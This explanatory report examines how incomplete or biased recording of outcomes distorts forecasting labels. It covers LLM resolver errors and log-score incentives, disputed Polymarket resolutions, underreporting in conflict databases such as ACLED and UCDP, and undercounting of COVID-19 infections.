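In this invented example, a pipeline generates 1,000 questions about events in a capital city and 1,000 about events in a remote district, and 20% of the events in each set happen. In the capital, the resolver finds clear evidence of the outcome for 95% of the events that happen and 80% of those that don't, since reporters there also write about strikes that were called off and votes that were postponed. In the district, those shares are only 30% and 5%.

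| | True rate | Rate if silence counts as "no" | Rate if unclear cases are dropped | Questions left after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 20% | 19% | 23% | 830 |
| District | 20% | 6% | 60% | 100 |

Counting a lack of reports as "no" makes the district look much calmer than it is. Dropping the unclear cases makes it look much more dangerous than it is and leaves a dataset in which 89% of the questions concern the capital, so we would learn little about the district from a test on that dataset.

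FutureSearch does most of its filtering before the outcome. Its agents keep a question only if they are "very certainly" able to resolve it later. This also favours well-covered subjects, but it can't favour "yes" over "no" on a given question, because nobody knows the answer yet. Dropping cases after the outcome can introduce that bias, and it works only if the resolver recognizes when it is unsure. The Gemini agents' record on annulments gives reason to doubt that it will.

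### Are resolver errors only noise?

Turtel and colleagues argue that "resolution errors introduce noise but do not induce endogenous reward signals". They use "endogenous" to describe rewards that depend on the model's own influence over the resolver. They are right that the model cannot influence the resolver to give a favourable label, because the resolver never receives the forecasts and the events are already over.

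Noise is a harder claim to defend. The most favourable case is an error that strikes every question with the same probability e, whatever the outcome. With c = 1 − e and f = e, the formula for the reported rate becomes

r = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Suppose an event has probability p, and its recorded label is flipped at random with probability e. The label is then positive with probability r = e + (1 − 2e)p. A forecaster who reports q has an expected log score of r log q + (1 − r) log(1 − q). The slope of this is r/q − (1 − r)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = r, so the best-scoring report is r rather than p. Random flips therefore change the probability a model should report to score best, although they don't change which of two answers it should choose as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

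If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong (e = 0.05), the best report for an event with true probability p is 0.05 + 0.9p. That is 5.9% when the true probability is 1%, and 94.1% when it is 99%. For the 1% event, a forecaster who honestly reports 1% has an expected log-score penalty of 0.281, compared with 0.224 for one who reports 5.9%. If the labels were all correct, the expected penalties would be 0.056 for the honest forecaster and 0.089 for the other.

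The gap is large because the log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Turtel and colleagues restrict forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999. If the model forecasts 0.001 and the resolver wrongly labels the question "yes", the penalty is 6.9, about as much as the model would accumulate over 6,900 correctly labelled questions with the same forecast.

### Clamping

Paleka and colleagues analyse a cruder way of adapting to label errors. They imagine a set of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with each label flipped with probability e. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an expected log penalty of 1/2 + e. Another forecaster "clamps", which means raising every forecast below some threshold t to t and lowering every forecast above 1 − t to 1 − t. The expected penalty becomes

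1/2 + e − t(1 + 2e) − log(1 − t)

Differentiating with respect to t and setting the result to zero gives t = 2e/(1 + 2e). With e = 0.05, this is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. The forecaster does best by keeping every forecast between 9.1% and 90.9%.

The threshold is higher than the 5% that the earlier formula gives for an impossible event because clamping assigns one forecast to a whole group of questions. The questions below the threshold have true probabilities between 0 and 0.091, which average about 0.0455. The resolver will label a fraction 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0455 ≈ 0.091 of them "yes", so 0.091 is the best single forecast for the group.

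Clamping lowers the expected penalty from 0.550 to 0.545. Reporting 0.05 + 0.9p on every question lowers it further, to 0.543. These gains are small because few questions in an evenly spread set have extreme probabilities. The gains would be larger in a set with many rare events, and a model trained on such a set would learn to give one-in-a-thousand events a probability of about 5%. An error rate of 0.05 is plausible, since Paleka and colleagues cite rates of 1% to 5% for an earlier resolver that relied on the search service Perplexity.

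### Errors in one direction

A resolver that treats a lack of reports as "no" can miss events that happened. If it misses some but never invents any, the probability of a "yes" label is r = cp, where p is the event's true probability and c is the chance that the resolver catches an event that happened. Every forecast trained on these labels should then be lower than the true probability.

Two resolvers can have the same error rate and still teach a model very different things. Imagine a set of questions where 30% of the events happen. One resolver flips 5% of the labels at random. The other misses one event in six and makes no other mistakes, so it also gets 5% of its labels wrong. The best reports under the two resolvers are:

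| True probability | Labels flipped at random | One event in six missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.083 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Random label flips pull forecasts towards 50%, whereas missed events pull every forecast down. Some kinds of event will be missed more often than others. If the labels capture 99% of wars but only 40% of changes to a sanctions list, then for a war and a sanctions change that are each 50% likely, the best-scoring forecasts would be 49.5% and 20%. The model would therefore learn to underestimate how often obscure events happen.

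FutureSearch's human check found one false "yes" and one false "no", which is too few to show how lopsided the resolver's errors are. Because "no" outcomes were more than twice as common, these counts would imply that the resolver misses events at more than twice the rate at which it reports ones that didn't happen, but a single error of each kind is not enough to estimate either rate. The sanctions question is better evidence that the errors follow a pattern, because the Gemini agents failed there for a reason that would apply to other questions about databases. Bosse and colleagues warn that a vote among several agents cannot remove mistakes that the agents share.

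Turtel and colleagues used one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as their resolver and do not report an error rate for it. Its errors may have been few, and the trained model did improve on Metaculus. But calling the errors noise assumes they don't depend on the subject or the outcome, and the FutureSearch results give reason to doubt that.

### Paid for the event or for the ruling

Human resolvers have similar problems, and prediction markets leave a public record of them. Ye and colleagues drew their training questions from one such market, Polymarket. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the outcome stands unless someone else disputes it. If disputes persist, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), voters who get the answer wrong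 lose some of their stake. But the vote determines which answer counts as right, so a voter has reason to predict what the other voters will choose.

In spring 2026, Polymarket users bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large reserve of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale in a filing on 1 June. Polymarket then added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count. In the UMA vote, about 98.6% of the voting power backed "No", and the market resolved that way.

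The investment firm Galaxy (2026), which held "Yes" shares and so had money at stake, objected that under the original rules the outcome depended only on whether Strategy sold by the deadline, not on whether anyone knew about the sale by then. Galaxy reports that the price of "Yes" rose from 10 cents on the dollar to about 80 after the filing, then fell below one cent within seconds of Polymarket posting its note. By then traders knew that the sale had taken place in May, so they were predicting only the ruling.

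In the report's notation, y was 1 and s was 0 because of a reporting delay of at most a few days. The best forecast for this market was the probability that Strategy would both sell and disclose the sale by 31 May. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) removes part of this problem by dating each Polymarket event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rules, instead of by the day the market resolved. This removes the delay from disputes and votes, but it would still date Strategy's sale to 1 June.

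A larger dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the rules, which required images "taken and released" in that period, so this time bettors knew that late publication would not count. The outcome depended on "a consensus of credible reporting".

Zelenskyy then appeared in a jacket, collared shirt and matching trousers, and many outlets called it a suit. Opponents said the jacket was too stylized to count. DL News quotes one UMA community member who replied that the rules "ask if the media believes it is a suit". On that reading, the cut of the jacket did not matter, but the voters disagreed. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records three votes, each with more than 92% against "Yes", and the market resolved "No" on 8 July after $242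 million of trading.

Looking up how UMA voters had ruled before would have reliably helped a forecaster, while studying the clothes or counting the headlines would not. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* notes that UMA had already decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. Some voters may also have had their own reasons to prefer one answer. Galaxy cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that, in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the market. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.

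### When someone can change the source

Naming a single source avoids arguments over what counts as a consensus, but bettors then need to interfere with only one source. In November 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture a road junction in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. Under the rules, as copied on the tracking site Struct, the junction would count as captured if any part of it was shaded red on a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. "Temporary glitches or errors" in the map would not count.

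Shortly before the Polymarket market resolved, somebody shaded the junction red on ISW's map. The market paid out on "Yes", and by the next morning the shading was gone. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that Ukraine was still fighting for the town and that some long-shot bets stood to return as much as 33,000%. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), ISW called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and dated it to the night of 15–16 November, but did not say who made it or why. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the change earlier, on the morning of the 15th. ISW told 404 Media that it objects to anyone using its maps to settle bets.

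This was a false report, with y equal to 0 and s equal to 1. If somebody made the edit for money, which nobody has shown, the error was also systematic rather than random. Bets on unlikely outcomes pay the most, so bettors have the strongest reason to fake reports of those outcomes. A model trained on such markets would learn to overestimate the probability of those outcomes.

Bettors have also tried to remove a real event from the record. On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh, and Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent, reported it in the Times of Israel. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the market's rules an intercepted missile did not count. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how strangers asked him to change the story to say that only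 fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen. One circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree. Another wrote that the bettors stood to lose $900,000 and would spend at least as much to "finish" him.

Fabian refused to change the story and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. One bettor had also offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to make the change. Fabian worries that other reporters might accept such an offer.

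## Armed conflict: events counted from media reports

News stories like Fabian's are also the main source for the databases that researchers use to count attacks and deaths in war. Forecasters train models on these databases to warn of coming violence. An unreported attack is therefore missing from a model's inputs as well as its labels.

### How reports become records

Three databases supply much of the data. Staff at ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project, read news reports, statements from aid groups and government sources. They enter each battle, bombing, riot or protest with its date, place, type and number of deaths, and publish updates weekly.

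The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), in Sweden, also uses human coders but counts fighting as an armed conflict only if it causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) explains that coders give each event a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths and choose cautiously when in doubt. If an article says only that "many" people died, they enter three. Fighting that kills 40 people in a year can fall below the threshold if the coders can document only 20 of the deaths.

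GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, uses software to extract events from articles by thousands of outlets. One event can produce many rows, so a count of rows partly measures how much journalists wrote. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) uses GDELT to measure coverage and ACLED to measure conflict.

Researchers usually check machine-coded databases against human-coded ones, as Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*. That check can reveal articles the software misread, but not attacks that no outlet reported, because both databases will have missed them.

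Forecasters turn records into labels by dividing the map into countries or squares about 55 km across, dividing time into months, and checking whether the database lists an event for each place and month. Most of the labels are zeros. In *Mobile phone coverage and violent conflict* (2021), which covers 32 African countries, the chance of a conflict event in a given square and month is 0.39%.

Other models predict change. Nemkova's predicts whether deaths over the next 30 days will exceed 130% of the recent level. Under-reporting doesn't distort this target as long as ACLED records a constant share of deaths, because a country where it always records half of them will show the same percentage rise as one where it records them all. But if deaths rise from 100 to 150 while the phone network fails and the recorded share falls from 60% to 40%, the database will list 60 deaths in both periods,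 and the label will be "no escalation".

### Do mobile phones cause violence or reports of it?

Phone networks are at the centre of the best-known dispute about these data. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, found more violence in parts of Africa with mobile coverage and argued that phones help armed groups to organize. The political scientist Chris Clary objected that phones might instead make violence easier to report, according to Popular Science's *Can The Expansion Of Cell Phone Coverage Lead To Violent Conflict?*

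Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested this in Afghanistan by checking which insurgent attacks in the US military's own log had appeared in the international news. Vesco and colleagues report that only 28.5% of the deadly attacks logged for 2008 had appeared. Attacks in areas with mobile coverage were more likely to be reported.

Weidmann then estimated the effect of phone coverage on violence twice. He found a positive effect using attacks reported in the news, but none using the military log. A model trained on news reports from Afghanistan would therefore have learned to predict more attacks where there was phone coverage, mainly because people there could call journalists.

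A small difference in reporting rates can produce this pattern. Suppose 1,000 attacks take place in areas with coverage and 1,000 in areas without, and the press reports 37% of the first group and 30% of the second. The database then lists 370 and 300 attacks, so violence looks 23% more common where there is coverage.

Weidmann describes the military log as containing almost all insurgent attacks, but soldiers also miss some kinds of events. Vesco and colleagues cite research from Iraq in which military sources mostly recorded the deaths of combatants, while journalists were more likely to report incidents involving civilians. They also cite Weidmann's earlier *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data* (2015), in which only 53% of events in UCDP's Afghan data and the military log overlapped. Gaps in the log could have hidden a real effect of phones only if soldiers missed more attacks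 in areas with phone coverage than in areas without it, which seems unlikely.

No such log exists for most of Africa, so Weidmann proposed a test that needs only the media data. Journalists will probably hear about an attack that kills 20 people whether or not there is a phone signal nearby. If phones only increase reporting, their apparent effect should shrink as attacks get deadlier. Weidmann sorted the African events by number of deaths, re-estimated the effect for successive groups, and found that it did shrink. This suggests reporting bias, but the effect would also shrink if phones were more useful for organizing small attacks than large ones.

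### The reply

Hollenbach and Pierskalla (2017) responded in *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data* by showing that the decline depends on how the events are sorted. By UCDP's best estimate, 161 of the events in 2008 killed nobody and 164 killed one person, so hundreds of events tie. When they broke the ties at random, they saw Weidmann's pattern if they sorted by the high estimate of deaths, but not if they sorted by the best estimate. In models that follow each square over three years, the effect stayed level or grew with the number of deaths.

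They also reasoned that reporting bias should be worst far from the capital, where there are few journalists. They found a larger phone effect near the capital and took this as evidence against bias. This evidence is weak because the difference was not statistically significant in one of their two models and only marginally significant in the other.

Their most informative test asks how much underreporting it would take to remove the effect. They added invented events to squares that had neither mobile coverage nor recorded violence, as if the press had missed real attacks there, and ran the analysis again, 1,000 times for each level of underreporting. In one version they put the invented events where other characteristics made violence likely, and in another they placed them at random. The table gives the results for the models that follow squares over time:

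| Share of events recorded in areas without coverage | Runs with a positive phone effect, likely locations | Runs with a positive phone effect, random locations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 85% | 97% | 89% |
| 80% | 93% | 79% |
| 75% | 86% | 66% |

In models that compare places at a single time, the effect was positive in practically every run, even with 25% of events missing.

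The 25% is a shortfall relative to areas with coverage. In the example above, the press reports 37% of attacks in areas with coverage and 30% in areas without, so the areas without coverage have about 81% of the reports they would have had with it. That corresponds to the 80% row, even though the press missed most attacks in both kinds of area. Hollenbach and Pierskalla associate the bottom row with reporting as poor as Afghanistan's and concede that bias at that level could threaten some of their results.

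The table also counts any effect above zero as a success, even if nine tenths of the effect disappeared in that run. The simulations therefore make it hard to attribute the whole African finding to reporting, at least in the models that compare places, but the true effect could still be much smaller than the original estimate. This is compatible with Weidmann's published abstract, which describes the effect as "partly due to higher reporting rates".

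Later studies differ on whether mobile phones increase or reduce violence. *Mobile phone coverage and violent conflict* found that coverage in Africa raises the chance of a conflict event the next month by 0.28 percentage points, a large effect given the average chance of 0.39%. Shapiro and Weidmann, in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found that phones reduced insurgent violence in Iraq, and *Mobile phone access and insurgent violence* found a drop of two percentage points in the likelihood of an attack in Afghanistan. Perhaps the effect depends on the war, since civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan could use phones to inform on insurgents.

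### Events that arrive late

These studies used records that were years old, so there had been time to add missing events. A system that warns of violence a month ahead has to rely on recent records, which are far from complete in ACLED.

Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's African data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each event first appeared. For the week beginning 17 June 2024, the first download listed 445 events, and by late December the count had risen to 870.

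More than half of all events appeared within two weeks and about 84% within 20 weeks. Deadlier events tended to appear sooner, as did protests, whose organizers often want publicity. Events in democracies appeared sooner than those in closed autocracies, and lighter government censorship was also associated with faster reporting.

Delays differed between countries, so a single correction would not account for them. In Sudan, ACLED added most events either within the first five weeks or after a very long delay. In Cameroon, it was most likely to add a still-missing event at around 13 weeks.

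A forecaster who ignored the delay in listing events would conclude every week that conflict had just fallen. If ACLED has listed only 51% of the latest week's events, as in June 2024, the true number would have to reach about 2.5 times its usual level before the record showed a 30% rise. The distortion is probably smaller for deaths, because the deadliest events enter the record first.

Training on old data doesn't prepare a model for reporting delays, because the final weeks of an old series look complete by the time anyone trains on it. The developer needs saved copies of the database as it stood on each forecast date. Razakason and colleagues describe the delays but don't correct for them, though they suggest adapting epidemiologists' nowcasting methods.

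Razakason and colleagues also consider the problem negligible for research on completed data, but a case in their appendix gives some reason for doubt. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 old events in South Sudan from a single source, more than twice the 1,738 it listed there for all of 2023. They reasonably left this batch out of their delay estimates, but anyone who had trained a model on South Sudan the week before had used labels that were missing thousands of events. Delay estimates also can't account for events that never enter ACLED.

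### Language models and neglected wars

Nemkova asks whether uneven coverage also affects language models, which learn about wars largely from text. For each of 22 countries, she divided the number of English-language articles in GDELT by the number of events in ACLED between January 2020 and February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, about 220 times as many.

Some of this gap comes from the choice of countries. Belarus and Poland have very high ratios of articles to events because they have hardly any armed conflict. Ukraine, with 1.1 million articles, falls in the middle because it also has 266,664 events. But if ACLED misses more events in Myanmar than in Israel, the real gap is larger.

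She then tested two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, on 660 cases, 30 months for each country. In 132 of them, deaths rose above the 130% threshold. For comparison, she trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 11 features of recent violence, such as total deaths and whether they were rising, without including which country each case came from.

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted escalations that happened) with recall (the share of escalations the model predicted). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. Always predicting escalation gives a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 0.4/1.2, or 0.333.

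| | All 660 cases | Up to 2 articles per event (53 escalations) | 2 to 10 articles (74 escalations) | Over 10 articles (5 escalations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.333 | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| Logistic regression | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with event counts | 0.252 | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
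| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the most-covered countries, so it missed all five escalations there. Nemkova concludes that language models "do not forecast conflict—they categorize it", and that people in neglected wars get qualitatively worse AI.

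The first half of that is true of these answers, but it follows almost inevitably from the set-up. In the main test, the language models received only a country and a date, whereas the logistic regression had the recent death figures. Nobody can tell from "Somalia" and "March 2025" whether deaths are about to rise above their recent level, unless they remember that month, so it is sensible to give the same answer for a country every month.

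F1 is also a poor way to tell the two behaviours apart, because pure categorizing could have scored higher than the logistic regression. Nemkova's results by country are enough to calculate the best F1 possible with a fixed answer for each country. Answering "yes" every month for the 12 countries with the most escalations, and "no" for the rest, would catch 104 of the 132 escalations with 360 alarms. That gives an F1 of 208/492, or 0.423, compared with the logistic regression's 0.402. Choosing those 12 countries takes hindsight, so 0.423 is an upper limit for fixed answers and not a fair comparison.

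The evidence that coverage caused the difference is weaker still. Many of the least-covered countries have long-running wars, while two of the four most-covered, Belarus and Poland, do not. A model may predict escalation in Somalia and not in Poland because only Somalia is at war. Llama's precision and recall for Israel, the most-covered country, imply that it predicted escalation there in all 30 months, as it did for Myanmar. The most-covered group also had only five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel, so a single hit or miss changes recall by 20 percentage points.

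In her second test, Nemkova gave the language models ACLED's event counts for three earlier months, and their predictions got worse. In the middle group, precision fell to 0.188 for Llama and 0.155 for GPT-4o, below the 0.224 that comes from always answering "yes". One possible reason is that the models predicted further increases when counts had been rising, even though a violent few months raise the baseline and make another 30% rise less likely.

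Even here, the comparison with the logistic regression is uneven. The language models were given counts of events but not of deaths, and the counts stopped before the 30-day window used for the regression's features. Nemkova acknowledges the first difference and leaves richer inputs to future work. Both language models also date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Neither could search the news, unlike the forecasters trained by Ye and colleagues.

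ACLED supplies the labels as well as the regression's inputs, so the regression's score would look the same whether it had learned about violence or about reporting. If reports from a district come in bursts when a journalist visits, for example, a model with last month's figures can learn the timing of the visits. This weakens Nemkova's argument that sparse records can't explain the language models' failure in neglected countries, which relies on the regression having used the same records and done about as well there as elsewhere.

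### Estimating what two lists missed

With no outside measurement, researchers can still use capture-recapture on the overlap between two sources. Suppose a newspaper archive lists 200 attacks, a human rights group lists 150, and 60 are on both lists. The estimated total is

N = n₁n₂/m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. Here that gives 200 × 150/60 = 500. The lists contain 290 different attacks between them, so about 210 are on neither.

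When large attacks tend to reach both lists, the lists aren't independent and the estimate is too low. Suppose there really are 500 attacks, of which 100 are large and 400 small:

| | Attacks | Newspaper finds | Rights group finds | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 80% (80) | 70% (70) | 56 |
| Small | 400 | 30% (120) | 20% (80) | 24 |
| Total | 500 | 200 | 150 | 80 |

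The lists are as long as before, but the overlap is 80, so the estimate falls to 30,000/80 = 375. The usual 95% interval runs from about 330 to 420, which excludes the true number without indicating that anything is wrong. Anyone who can separate large attacks from small ones can correct this by estimating each group separately. That gives 80 × 70/56 = 100 large attacks and 120 × 80/24 = 400 small ones, for the correct total of 500.

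Sources that concentrate on different areas cause the opposite error. Suppose half of the 500 attacks take place in government areas, where the newspaper finds 60% and the rights group 20%, and half in rebel areas, where the newspaper finds 20% and the rights group 40%. The lists still have 200 and 150 entries, but they share only 50, and the estimate rises to 600. Failing to recognize that two entries describe the same attack also raises the estimate. Such matches are easy to miss when a report gives only the district, which is common for remote places.

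Both kinds of dependence occur in real wars. In Iraq, large events were more likely than small ones to appear in both US military records and the Iraq Body Count, a list compiled largely from the press. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count* reports that everyone involved accepts that this bias exists but disagrees about its size. In Guatemala, as Razakason and colleagues recount, newspapers gave an urban view of state killings, while interviews with witnesses gave a rural one. The statistician Fewster (2015) warns that capture-recapture estimates are often sensitive to such differences in the chance of capture.

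### A model for the events and a model for the reporting

Capture-recapture gives a total, but a forecaster needs a probability for each place and month. Cook, Blas and colleagues, in *Two Wrongs Make a Right* (2017), extended the idea to do this. Let p be the chance of an event in a given country and month, and let c₁ and c₂ be the chances that two news agencies report it if it happens. Assuming no false reports, there are four possible results:

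- both report it: p·c₁·c₂
- only the first does: p·c₁(1 − c₂)
- only the second does: p(1 − c₁)c₂
- neither does: (1 − p) + p(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

If p, c₁ and c₂ were the same everywhere, solving these equations would give the capture-recapture formula. Cook and colleagues let all three depend on the country's characteristics and search for the values that make the observed pattern of reports most likely. To help separate events from reporting, they also include the number of stories unrelated to conflict that each agency published about the country, which should affect only the reporting.

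They applied this to government repression in Africa, as reported by the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse. With an ordinary model, they found no relationship between a country's wealth and repression (coefficient 0.020, standard error 0.062). With the corrected model, they found less repression in richer countries (coefficient −0.292, standard error 0.145). They argue that the difference had been hidden because repression in rich countries is more likely to make the news.

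In simulations, the agencies missed about 35% and 20% of events, and missed more of them in some kinds of places than in others. The 95% interval from an ordinary model contained the true effect in none of 1,000 runs, while the interval from the full method contained it 96.3% of the time. For a version that assumed a constant reporting rate for each agency, the figure was only 11.1%, so allowing the rate to vary is essential. The full method also worked when the sources were moderately correlated.

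Those simulations generated data from the kind of model the method assumes, so they show that it works when its assumptions are roughly right. These assumptions may not hold for two international agencies, because reporters from both go to the same press conferences and have trouble reaching the same villages. An editor who sends someone to cover unrest will also get other stories from that country, so the count of unrelated stories may not be independent of events.

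Cook and colleagues use the simpler overlap method to estimate that the two agencies together missed 14% of repression events. The real figure is higher if the agencies tend to miss the same events. The international press missed over 70% of the deadly Afghan attacks, though those were a different kind of event in a different country.

Bagozzi, Brandt and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias in Machine- and Human-Coded Data*, compared the method's results with an outside measure of human rights protection in Africa and found that machine-coded data were as valid as human-coded data. Using software can therefore save money on human coders, but software and people reading similar news stories will miss the same unreported events. A harder test would be to apply the method to the news from Afghanistan and compare the result with the military log.

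The method would need changes for ACLED, which drew on between 70 and 232 sources in the years from 1997 to 2012. Cook and colleagues suggest grouping them into international, national and regional sources. They point out that ten sources account for nearly three quarters of the events, so a long list of sources may contain less independent information than it appears to.

### Asking the people who code the data

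Vesco and colleagues address the narrower problem of how many people died in the events that UCDP did record. They asked 13 UCDP coders to judge how likely various true death tolls were, given the figure in the database. For an event with 13 recorded deaths, one coder put 64% on exactly 13, 19% on 14 to 24, 12% on 4 to 12, and the rest on other ranges. They then fitted a curve to the coders' answers to produce a range for the true death toll from any recorded number.

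The coders believe the database undercounts deaths, especially in small events. The fitted curve adds about 100% to an event with one recorded death and about 30% to an event with 100. A district with 100 separate killings would go from 100 deaths to about 200, while a district with a single massacre of 100 would go to about 130. The coders think the figures are slightly too high for events with more than roughly 23,000 recorded deaths.

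For forecasting, this is an improvement on UCDP's low and high estimates, which were never meant as a confidence interval. A model can train on a range of plausible death tolls instead of treating "3" as exact when it may stand for "many". But Vesco and colleagues left the quality of information in each country out of the final version, because users would have had to judge it for every event. Two events of the same type with ten recorded deaths get the same correction regardless of how many reporters work in the country, so the correction can't remove differences in reporting between countries. It also doesn't cover events that UCDP never recorded.

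Their main check was to leave out one coder at a time and see how well the others' answers predicted that coder's. This measures agreement among colleagues who had the same training and read the same kinds of reports, so their answers could all be wrong in the same direction.

Checking how accurately coders record deaths from media reports requires a count that doesn't depend on the press. The Kosovo Memory Book comes close to providing one for the Kosovo conflict. The Humanitarian Law Centre in Belgrade compiled it to record the people killed between 1998 and 2000, and researchers consider it nearly complete. Such work is slow and usually has to wait until the fighting is over, when forecasts of that conflict are no longer needed.

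## Epidemics: reported cases and actual infections

For most wars, a count that doesn't depend on the press arrives years late, if at all. In the COVID-19 pandemic, health researchers checked the official case counts within months by testing random samples of the population, including people who had never felt ill or seen a doctor. The official counts had missed most infections, and the share they missed changed a great deal over time.

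### From infection to published case

A person who catches the virus usually enters the case count only if they develop symptoms, decide to get a test and find somewhere that offers one. The test then has to come back positive, and the laboratory has to send the result to a health agency, which publishes it. Epidemiologists call the share of infections that are counted the ascertainment rate, which is the reporting probability c for infections.

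Suppose that 60% of 1,000 infected people develop symptoms, half of those get a test, the test detects 90% of infections, and the agency publishes every positive result. The count is then 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 270, so c, the share of infections reported, is 27%. If new test sites raise the share of people with symptoms who get a test from 50% to 75%, the count rises by half to 405, even though the number of infections is still 1,000. A model trained on these counts will learn a false increase in infections.

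*Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* estimates that the country had about 6.5 million infections by 18 April 2020, nine times the 721,245 confirmed cases. It attributes 84% of the gap to incomplete testing and 16% to incorrect test results. These are modelled figures with wide ranges, and the true number of infections could have been 3 to 20 times the confirmed count.

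The rules for counting cases also change. *Omicron SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England during February 2022* describes several changes that winter. People with a positive rapid test no longer needed a laboratory test to confirm it, and demand for tests sometimes exceeded supply. From 31 January, the national figures included reinfections for the first time. A model trained on English case counts from before that date and tested on later ones would therefore have been tested on a different quantity from the one it was trained to predict.

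Test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, is an imperfect correction for changes in testing because it depends on who gets tested. Suppose 1,000 tests find 100 cases one week and 2,000 tests find 140 the next. Cases have risen 40% while positivity has fallen from 10% to 7%. Infections may have risen or fallen, depending on how likely the extra 1,000 people were to be infected compared with the first 1,000. Irons and Raftery (2021) point out in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* that case counts tend to underestimate infections while positivity tends to overestimate them. *Using test positivity and reported case rates to estimate state-level COVID-19 prevalence* combines the two measures and concludes that US states had typically reported around one in three infections by the end of 2020.

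Reported cases are even less reliable for comparing countries. *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections* estimates that the share of symptomatic cases detected in March 2020 ranged from 2.4% in Bangladesh to 99.6% in Chile, with France at 4.8% and Cyprus at 85.5%. These estimates rely on a model and the extremes may be wrong, but even a much smaller spread would make a ranking of countries by reported cases close to useless.

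### What random samples found

Indiana ran the first statewide random survey of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States. *Population Point Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Based on a Statewide Random Sample* (Menachemi, Yiannoutsos and colleagues, 2020) describes how the state drew names from tax records, contacted 15,495 people aged 12 or over, and tested 3,658 of them between 25 and 29 April 2020. Each person could have a swab test for current infection and a blood test for antibodies, which the body makes in response to infection and which persist for some time.

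After weighting the sample to match the state's population, they estimated that 1.74% of people had a current infection and 1.09% had antibodies from a past one. Allowing for overlap, about 2.8% of people, or 187,802, had caught the virus. The state had confirmed 17,792 cases, so c was about 9.5%. Of those with a current infection, 44% reported no symptoms in the previous two weeks, and few of them would have had a reason to seek a test.

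The antibody test gave a false positive in about 0.4% of uninfected people, which matters when only about 1% of people test positive. In a sample of about 3,500, around 14 of the 38 positive results would be false. The inverse formula p = (r − f)/(c − f) corrects for this if c is the chance that the test detects past infection and f is the chance of a false positive. With c = 1 and f = 0.004, the antibody figure falls from 1.09% to about 0.7%. Total infections would then be roughly nine times the confirmed cases instead of 10.6 times.

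A larger worry is that only 24% of those contacted took part, and people who suspected they had the virus may have been more willing to do so. But this can't account for the whole gap between estimated infections and confirmed cases. The 2.8% estimate implies about 102 infected participants. Even if they were the only infected people among all 15,495 contacted, the true rate would be 0.66%, or about 44,000 people statewide, still 2.5 times the confirmed count.

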